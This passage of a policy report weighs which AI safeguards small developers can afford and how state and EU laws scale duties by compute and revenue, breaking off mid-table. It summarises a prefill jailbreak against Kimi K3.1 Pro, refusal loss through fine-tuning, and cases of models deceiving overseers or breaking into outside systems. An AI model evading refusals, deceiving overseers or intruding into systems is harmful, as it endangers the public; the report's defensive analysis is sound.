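A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstract this way, so the two methods work better together, but no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. This is reassuring for simple facts, but less so if a capable model could explain a difficult paper to a novice and help plan the work.

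The researchers also tried training models on false information about biological threats. This didn't help, and it often increased the models' knowledge. A small developer would do better to stick with the simple filter.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot AI used data removal on a much larger scale, in its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot is not a small developer in terms of computing. The case is still useful because it tests the method on a highly capable model and against a different danger.

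Moonshot noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data, which developers use between pretraining and the final stages, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

It then compared two versions of the model on an internal test. Each version received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

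| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The scores for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the data cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, so the released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor. This result is far weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

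There are two likely reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the removal came too late to affect what Kimi K3 had learned in pretraining. Second, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Facts about dangerous viruses are probably easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking skill is from general programming skill.

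Moonshot's goal was modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like DeepSeek's tiers, this goal ties the limit to what other companies have released, so the limit will loosen as closed models improve.

Nobody outside Moonshot appears to have tested the effect of the removal. Outsiders can download the released model, but to make the same comparison they would also need the version trained without the removal. Repeating the simulated network attack that NIST's CAISI and UK AISI ran on Kimi K3 would show how capable the new model is, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the removal, because Moonshot also gave the new model much more training.

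In an outside test, described in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they started its answers with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. Anyone running the weights on their own computer can easily do this. With refusals this weak, an attacker is limited mainly by the model's abilities, which Moonshot reduced only a little.

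Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. A small developer may find it hard to run a similar one, since measuring the effect properly means training the model twice, or at least repeating the later stages. It could try the experiment on a much smaller model first, but couldn't be sure the result would hold for the larger one.

### Developers who start with someone else's model

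Most small developers never pretrain a model, so they can't choose what it learns at that stage. They can try unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Unlearning costs far less than training a new model, but the knowledge often comes back. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier audits in which jailbreaks, a few examples in the prompt, or light training on a small number of harmful examples restored the knowledge.

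Newer methods may last longer. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tests one called REX on mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many parts, called experts, for each token. REX steers dangerous knowledge into particular experts, which the developer deletes before release. After ordinary fine-tuning, REX kept at least 78% of the removal for cyber knowledge, compared with at most 63% for the other methods. Because the fine-tuning took place before the deletion, the result shows that a developer can keep improving its own model without undoing the removal. It is much weaker evidence that the removal would survive an attacker retraining the model after release.

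A two-person team may do more good by choosing a base model whose developer removed dangerous training data than by adding any safeguard later. However, few such models are well documented. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

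## Which safeguards are too expensive for a small developer, and who else could provide them?

Free tools and shared data have made many safeguards cheap, but they can't supply scarce specialists, information too dangerous to publish, or staff to respond to alarms at any hour. A developer that wants to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service also faces an opponent with far more money.

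Four safeguards are costly for any developer: running uplift trials in biology, having experts red-team for chemical and biological risks, protecting model weights from theft, and continuously monitoring for misuse. Few small developers need all four, and governments, nonprofits, hosting companies or the developer of the original model can do some of the work.

### Uplift trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble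 the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but the difference could be due to chance.

One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four more than a year. That cost is 0.38% of the large developer's budget in the earlier cost model and 38% of the small developer's.

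Even at that price, the trial's result was uncertain because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The results also go out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In the DNA assembly task, 27 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 succeeded. Poor advice from the models was therefore a large part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models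 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Active Site, which ran the trial, has a new novice study under way in 2026, according to MATS's *Active Site*.

Some study designs are cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used 57 novices and no laboratory, and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. But the laboratory trial shows that a good written answer may be little help to someone who has to handle the cells. Small laboratory trials are also difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory.

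A developer far behind the frontier doesn't need any of this. METR explains that companies could once help rule out serious danger by showing that a model did worse than experts on biology tests, which are much cheaper to run than a trial. That stopped working for the leading models in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A developer therefore starts to need a trial when its model reaches about expert level. Several open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Beam, have already passed that level on at least one test.

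METR suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year and relying on quicker tests for the models released in between. This is reasonable for a company that hosts its model, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. As METR acknowledges, the approach doesn't work for a release that can't be reversed. A near-frontier developer that publishes its weights needs the evidence before release, and may have far less money than OpenAI to gather it.

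A small developer can get some of the evidence it needs from other companies' trials. If novices gain little from a stronger model with its filters off, they will probably gain little from a weaker one. The inference fails if the weaker model had extra training in biology, and it can't be more reliable than the original trial.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, biologists and chemists question a model and judge whether its answers would work. This is quicker than a trial, but few people know enough about dangerous pathogens to do it, and fewer can check the answers against classified information. The experts also can't freely share their best questions, because a detailed question may itself be a useful hint.

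Labs rarely publish what they pay these experts. If five specialists each worked 80 hours at $200 an hour, they would cost $80,000, or 1.6% of a $5 million budget. A small developer could probably afford that by the time it needed them. Finding five suitable people may be harder, especially when Meta engaged four organisations for biological work on one model, Muse Spark, according to the Future of Life Institute.

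Writing a good set of expert questions costs much more than one round of red-teaming. METR estimates a cost of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and gives a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Other developers can reuse such tests, but METR notes that models now tend to beat expert scores within months, after which the tests can no longer show that a model is safe.

Bounties are a cheaper way to get outside help, because the developer pays only for successful attacks. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology questions. The Future of Life Institute found no public bounty programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, and found that xAI had one but excluded model behaviour from it. Bounties mainly attract people who are good at jailbreaks.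 They can test whether the safeguards hold, but the developer still needs an expert to judge whether the answers are dangerous.

A developer needs a virologist somewhat earlier than it needs uplift trials, when its model starts to approach expert scores on specialised tests. Developers of translation models or simple customer service bots don't need one. Nor does a firm that fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on legal contracts, because this is unlikely to add to the model's knowledge of biology. But a firm does need one if it trains the same model on virology papers or connects it to laboratory software.

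The clearest example of a model that needs this work is the largest K2-Horizon, whose safety tests left out chemical and biological weapons.

### Protecting weights from theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with security experts from government, industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five security levels according to the attacker each should withstand.

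| Level | Attacker | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic measures that many ordinary companies already have |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | More of the same, applied consistently |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Four independent layers of security, protections built into hardware, and staff with experience of intelligence agencies |
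| SL5 | The same hackers' top priorities | Weights kept on a completely isolated network when not serving users, eight independent layers, and supervised access for everyone |

RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly with each security level. At the top, a small developer would have to defend against attackers with far larger budgets than its own. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400–800 million a year on cyber operations, at least 80 times the entire budget of a $5 million developer.

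In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible for anyone. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026. But in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, and said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops. If that guess is anywhere near right, even the richest labs couldn't keep a determined state out.

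RAND points out that a developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to protect them from theft. Most university groups and many near-frontier companies therefore don't need the most expensive of the four safeguards for the weights they release. They still need to protect any version they decided not to release, such as one that doesn't refuse requests. They should also publish a digital fingerprint of the official file, which costs almost nothing and lets people check that nobody has tampered with their copy.

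For a small developer with closed weights, theft is mainly a commercial problem until its model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can. Until then, a thief who wanted to cause harm could download a better model instead. Once the model has such a capability, the developer needs at least SL3, and probably help from a government.

The best-known model leaks didn't require a state's resources. Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and Mistral said in 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. A small company can cheaply reduce the risk of such leaks by giving fewer people copies of its models.

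Some small developers may have a training method that is worth more than their weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation may be enough to give one away.

### Continuous monitoring

The amount of computation needed for monitoring has fallen quickly. Anthropic's first published classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, in January 2025, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. A year later, Anthropic had a version that added about 1%.

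Engineers and analysts remain expensive. METR thinks recent classifiers of this kind probably took teams of software engineers months to develop. Someone then has to respond to the alarms. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year, or 15% of a $5 million budget.

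Most small hosts don't need staff on duty around the clock. They can suspend accounts automatically after repeated alarms and have two or three people take turns being on call. Round-the-clock staff become necessary when a user could do serious damage overnight, for instance with a model that writes working exploits as well as the best current models do.

The safeguards a developer needs depend on how its model is used as well as how capable it is. The developer of a companion chatbot for teenagers needs to respond within minutes when a user talks about suicide, even if the chatbot runs on an old and fairly weak model. The developer of a much more capable coding model may not need to respond that quickly.

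### Who could do the work instead?

Governments can provide testing that developers can't buy. According to NIST, CAISI's testing agreements let it work in classified settings with experts from across government, and developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. CAISI also has private tests, built with universities and other agencies, that no small developer could reproduce.

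Government testing has mostly gone to companies that could afford to do much of their own. CAISI's predecessor made its first agreements, in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, but CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 after their release, when nobody could withdraw the weights. CAISI is the American government's main point of contact for companies that want testing, so a small American developer could at least ask. A university in Abu Dhabi or a start-up in Seoul would probably have to look elsewhere.

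The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. A small developer could make outside testing more useful by deliberately offering hosted access for a few weeks first, then publishing the weights only if testers found nothing alarming. This would delay the release a little, and the developer would need someone willing to do the tests.

Weight security may also need public money. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. It would mainly help companies whose models would be priority targets for a foreign state. That excludes almost every small developer, which seems right because they need this protection much less.

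Nonprofit evaluators already do some of this work for smaller companies. Reflection AI, a start-up, used SecureBio's questions to test Beam, so it got expert material without hiring the experts. When nonprofits run tests themselves, they tend to choose the most capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported giving outside testers two to three weeks of continuous access. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 before release, and the Institute found no public mention of such tests for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

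More money wouldn't immediately lead to more uplift trials. METR says the main obstacle is a shortage of talented people, particularly to run operations, and that cost matters less than people assume.

Industry bodies can share the cost. The laboratory trial had funding from the nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and METR says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. If 20 developers split $1.9 million equally, each would pay $95,000, which is still 1.9% of a $5 million budget but a more reasonable expense.

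The Frontier Model Forum is a group of frontier AI companies, so small developers benefit from what it publishes but have no say in which models it tests. It also can't publish everything. Its *Latest from the FMF* says that a biology test set from another of its projects had to wait for a review of whether releasing it would be dangerous. To be evaluated on an unpublished test, a small developer might need to send its model to someone who has the questions.

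ROOST, a nonprofit launched in 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, offers free, open-source tools for reviewing harmful content and investigating abuse. These tools spare a small model host much of the engineering, but it still needs staff to use them.

Hosting companies are probably the best substitute for a developer's own continuous monitoring, because they can spread the cost of overnight staff across thousands of customers. Microsoft, for example, puts content filters on the OpenAI models it hosts and looks for patterns of abuse. But customers can apply to have some of these protections loosened, and someone who rents a machine to run downloaded weights generally doesn't get them. The audit of Kimi K3 also found that some hosts filter content and others don't.

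### What a product inherits from the model underneath

A small firm that builds on another company's model may inherit a lot of protection or almost none. The amount depends mostly on who runs the model and whether the firm changes it.

| What the firm does | Trained refusals | Filters and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a hosted model unchanged | Kept | The host's, at the settings the firm has chosen |
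| Fine-tunes a model on the host's service | May weaken | Usually the host's |
| Runs downloaded weights unchanged | Kept | Only what the firm adds |
| Fine-tunes downloaded weights | May weaken | Only what the firm adds |

Using a hosted model unchanged is by far the easiest way for a two-person company to get good safeguards. Those safeguards are incomplete, because the host may see the whole company as one customer and have trouble telling one abusive user from thousands of ordinary ones. OpenAI lets businesses attach an anonymous identifier to each user's requests so that it can act against that user without cutting off everyone else. The small company has to set this up, and it still has to deal with complaints about its own product.

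Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken trained refusals, as it can circuit breaking. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on an ordinary set of harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) still describes substantially lower refusal rates as a common result of training a model for a particular field.

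Harmful training data does far more damage than ordinary data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that after standard fine-tuning on harmful data, between 72% and 79% of attacks on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B succeeded, and a larger Qwen model became similarly vulnerable. These figures show what can happen when someone trains on harmful data deliberately or without checking the dataset, so they are a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary business data.

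The size of the loss also depends on how researchers measure it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied with requests more often than they gave harmful answers. A model may stop refusing but give a harmless or useless answer. A firm that counts only refusals could therefore overestimate how dangerous its model has become, particularly if the model is small and often incoherent.

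Repairing the safeguards of a fine-tuned model is getting cheaper. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety* proposes copying the part of the original model that governs refusals back into the fine-tuned one, with no further training. If this proves reliable, a small firm could repair its model without the original developer's data or computers. The method would restore only the original model's refusals, so it can't help if those were weak.

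A firm may also start from a model that someone else has fine-tuned. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines 14 versions of two small models from Meta and Alibaba, all publicly available on Hugging Face. Some developers had adapted them for ordinary tasks such as coding, while others had deliberately removed the refusals. Some of the model cards had no safety notes. A firm that picks one of these versions because it is good at coding can't assume that it still has the protections Meta or Alibaba gave the original.

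## How do laws set lighter duties for smaller developers?

Lawmakers have mostly spared small developers by setting thresholds for training compute and revenue. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A developer has no duties until it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and only light duties until its group's yearly revenue passes $500 million. The European Union (EU) sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP and has no revenue threshold, but it makes allowances for small companies and open models.

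Training costs give some idea of which developers these thresholds affect. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million and one of 10^26 about $208 million. A developer with a budget of $5 million a year can't afford a run near either threshold. The lighter tier in the state laws applies to a rarer kind of company, one that can spend about $200 million on a model but doesn't yet earn $500 million a year.

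### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small frontier developer counts as large if its parent company earned more than that amount.

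Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and the company's website and contact information. It doesn't have to include test results, and an ordinary model card can serve as the report.

Frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They also may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

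The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Most of the known 2026 cases in which models broke into other organisations' systems would probably not have qualified, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

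A large frontier developer has several more duties. It must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights and risks from internal use. It must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Its report on each frontier model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessments of its internal use. It must also give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it.

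Under SB 53, only large frontier developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to report an incident, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't. Its safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them.

Two details of the wording narrow the law's reach. First, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. This seems to exclude a two-person team that fine-tunes someone else's very large model. Second, the reports and frameworks cover only models above the threshold. If the training figures that Kaplan gave for Anthropic's 2026 models include everything the law counts, Anthropic could release most of those models without a report under SB 53, though it publishes system cards for them anyway.

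In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute line.

### How California's revenue line rose to $500 million

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill's threshold combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million that a developer spent training a model.

SB 53 originally had no financial threshold for its safety duties. In its July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Companies below that threshold would have had no duties under the bill, however much computing power they used.

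By September, the threshold was $500 million. A second analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among many changes made to address opposition. Lawmakers also dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

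Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million helped companies earning between those amounts. But the September version, which became law, also gave light duties to frontier developers below the threshold. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a very large model therefore has more duties under the final law than it would have had under the July proposal.

Such compromises were common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

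California's legislators knew that SB 53's thresholds might need to change. They wrote in the law that they aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. An earlier version would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covers. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Outsiders can check revenue more easily than training compute, which they usually have to estimate.

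According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), one of the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice is which companies the law should cover.

### New York and distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally measured developers' size by their spending on computing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a model counted as frontier only if it used more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost exceeded $100 million. A developer counted as large if it had trained such a model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

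The Act also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. At the prices assumed above, $5 million buys about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the ordinary threshold. The rule could therefore have covered a relatively cheap model that had acquired many of its abilities from an expensive one.

The RAISE Act still contained its distillation clause when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows. But Hochul had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes the amended scope as identical to California's apart from an academic exemption and a required connection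 to New York. California's law has no distillation clause and New York's no longer has one, so a distilled model now has to exceed the same threshold of 10^26 operations as any other model.

The amendments also replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold. This mainly helps start-ups that rely on investors' money rather than revenue. A company that spends $200 million on computing and has $50 million in revenue would have counted as large under the original test, but doesn't under the new one.

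Accredited colleges and universities are exempt for their academic research. The exemption probably makes little difference for now, because university models, including the largest K2-Horizon model, are far too small to reach the threshold.

New York is stricter than California in some respects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. Large frontier developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services every two years and pay a share of its oversight costs. The department can write further rules, so the duties could grow without a new law.

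Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike California's law, the Act gives whistleblowers no special protection. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, and the first to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its compute and revenue thresholds are the same as the other two states'.

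The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires only large frontier developers to have audits, every year from 2028. A company that becomes one after that has 90 days before the requirement applies. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

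The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. It doesn't require the auditor to test the model independently, so a company could pass with a weak framework that it followed carefully.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't have to be audited, but they must still meet New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill applied fines only to large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

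Under the Illinois law, registration and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, whereas Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. The firm's description is more accurate for which companies are covered, but the reporting deadlines, registration rules and audit requirements for those companies differ by state.

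### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers many more models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it generates text, speech, images or video, can do a wide range of tasks, and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Its provider must document it for regulators, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

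The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that its most advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The provider must test the model (including by red-teaming), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it.

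A provider can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as subject to the heavier duties, based on its abilities, its number of users or other evidence. A small developer with an unusually capable model therefore can't rely on low compute alone to avoid those duties.

Open-source developers don't have to prepare the documents for regulators and downstream businesses, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, let people freely use, change and share the model, and not charge for it. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't qualify, because companies with very large numbers of users need Meta's permission. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so the developer of a model trained with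 more than 10^25 FLOP has all of these duties even if it publishes the weights.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model, for example by fine-tuning it, normally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute. Almost no small fine-tuner will reach that threshold. For a model that took 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times what O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one of their models from scratch.

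The EU also published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which companies can sign to show how they comply. The Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees, and small mid-cap companies, which have fewer than 750. Companies must also meet financial limits to qualify for either group. Both groups can ask the EU's AI Office for support, for example when they have trouble finding qualified outside evaluators. However, a small company whose model poses systemic risk still has to assess and reduce that risk.

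Under the EU AI Act, fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Small businesses that break the Act's rules on AI systems, such as hiring software, face the lower of the two limits instead, but small model providers get no such concession. In theory, a start-up with €10 million in annual turnover could be fined €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

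The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems. They also extend some small-business concessions to small mid-cap companies, but leave the 10^25 FLOP threshold unchanged.

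### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The best-known proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of a discussion draft from June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft largely copied the states' definitions but added a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers too. Some companies in the lighter tier would then have no duties under the frontier rules, even if they trained a model above the compute threshold.

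Anthropic's June 2026 framework recommends different thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a start-up with huge investments and few sales, which the state laws would put in the lighter tier. Anthropic added that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

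In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that the bill represented the June proposals, so it probably uses similar thresholds. The bill has a separate threshold for blocking a model, which is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

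The draft would also override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this is especially harmful because the draft wouldn't let the Commerce Department set safety standards. If the thresholds proved to be wrong, only Congress could change them. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

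Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* reports that Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Act, would define a frontier model by what it can do rather than by a fixed amount of computing power. The bill would also give the government access to test these models. A small company could therefore be covered as soon as its model became capable enough. However, the company might not know it was covered until after training, a problem that compute thresholds avoid.

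### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

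All six are very large companies, so the accord leaves small developers out without needing a threshold. It also leaves out any large company that chooses not to sign.

### The thresholds compared

The table includes only instruments whose coverage is reasonably clear. "Above" means above every line in the row.

| Instrument | Compute line | Money line | Duties above | Duties below | Status in December 2026 |
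|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million group revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use | Over the compute line only: basic report, incidents within 15 days. Under it: none | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million group revenue | As in California, plus registration and fees | Over the compute line only: basic report, incidents within 72 hours. Under it: none | In force from January 2027 |
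| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million group revenue | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Over the compute line only: basic report, incidents within 72 hours. Under it: none | Starts January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary; fewer for open-source models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
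| Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 FLOP | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | The proposed federal obligations | None of those obligations | Proposal; related draft bill published in October |
| White House Accord | Covers signatories | Covers signatories | Safety team and outside auditor | None for companies that don't sign | Voluntary; six companies |

Where five developers fall under the state and EU laws depends on figures that are often missing:

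| Developer | Training compute | Revenue in 2025 | State laws | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
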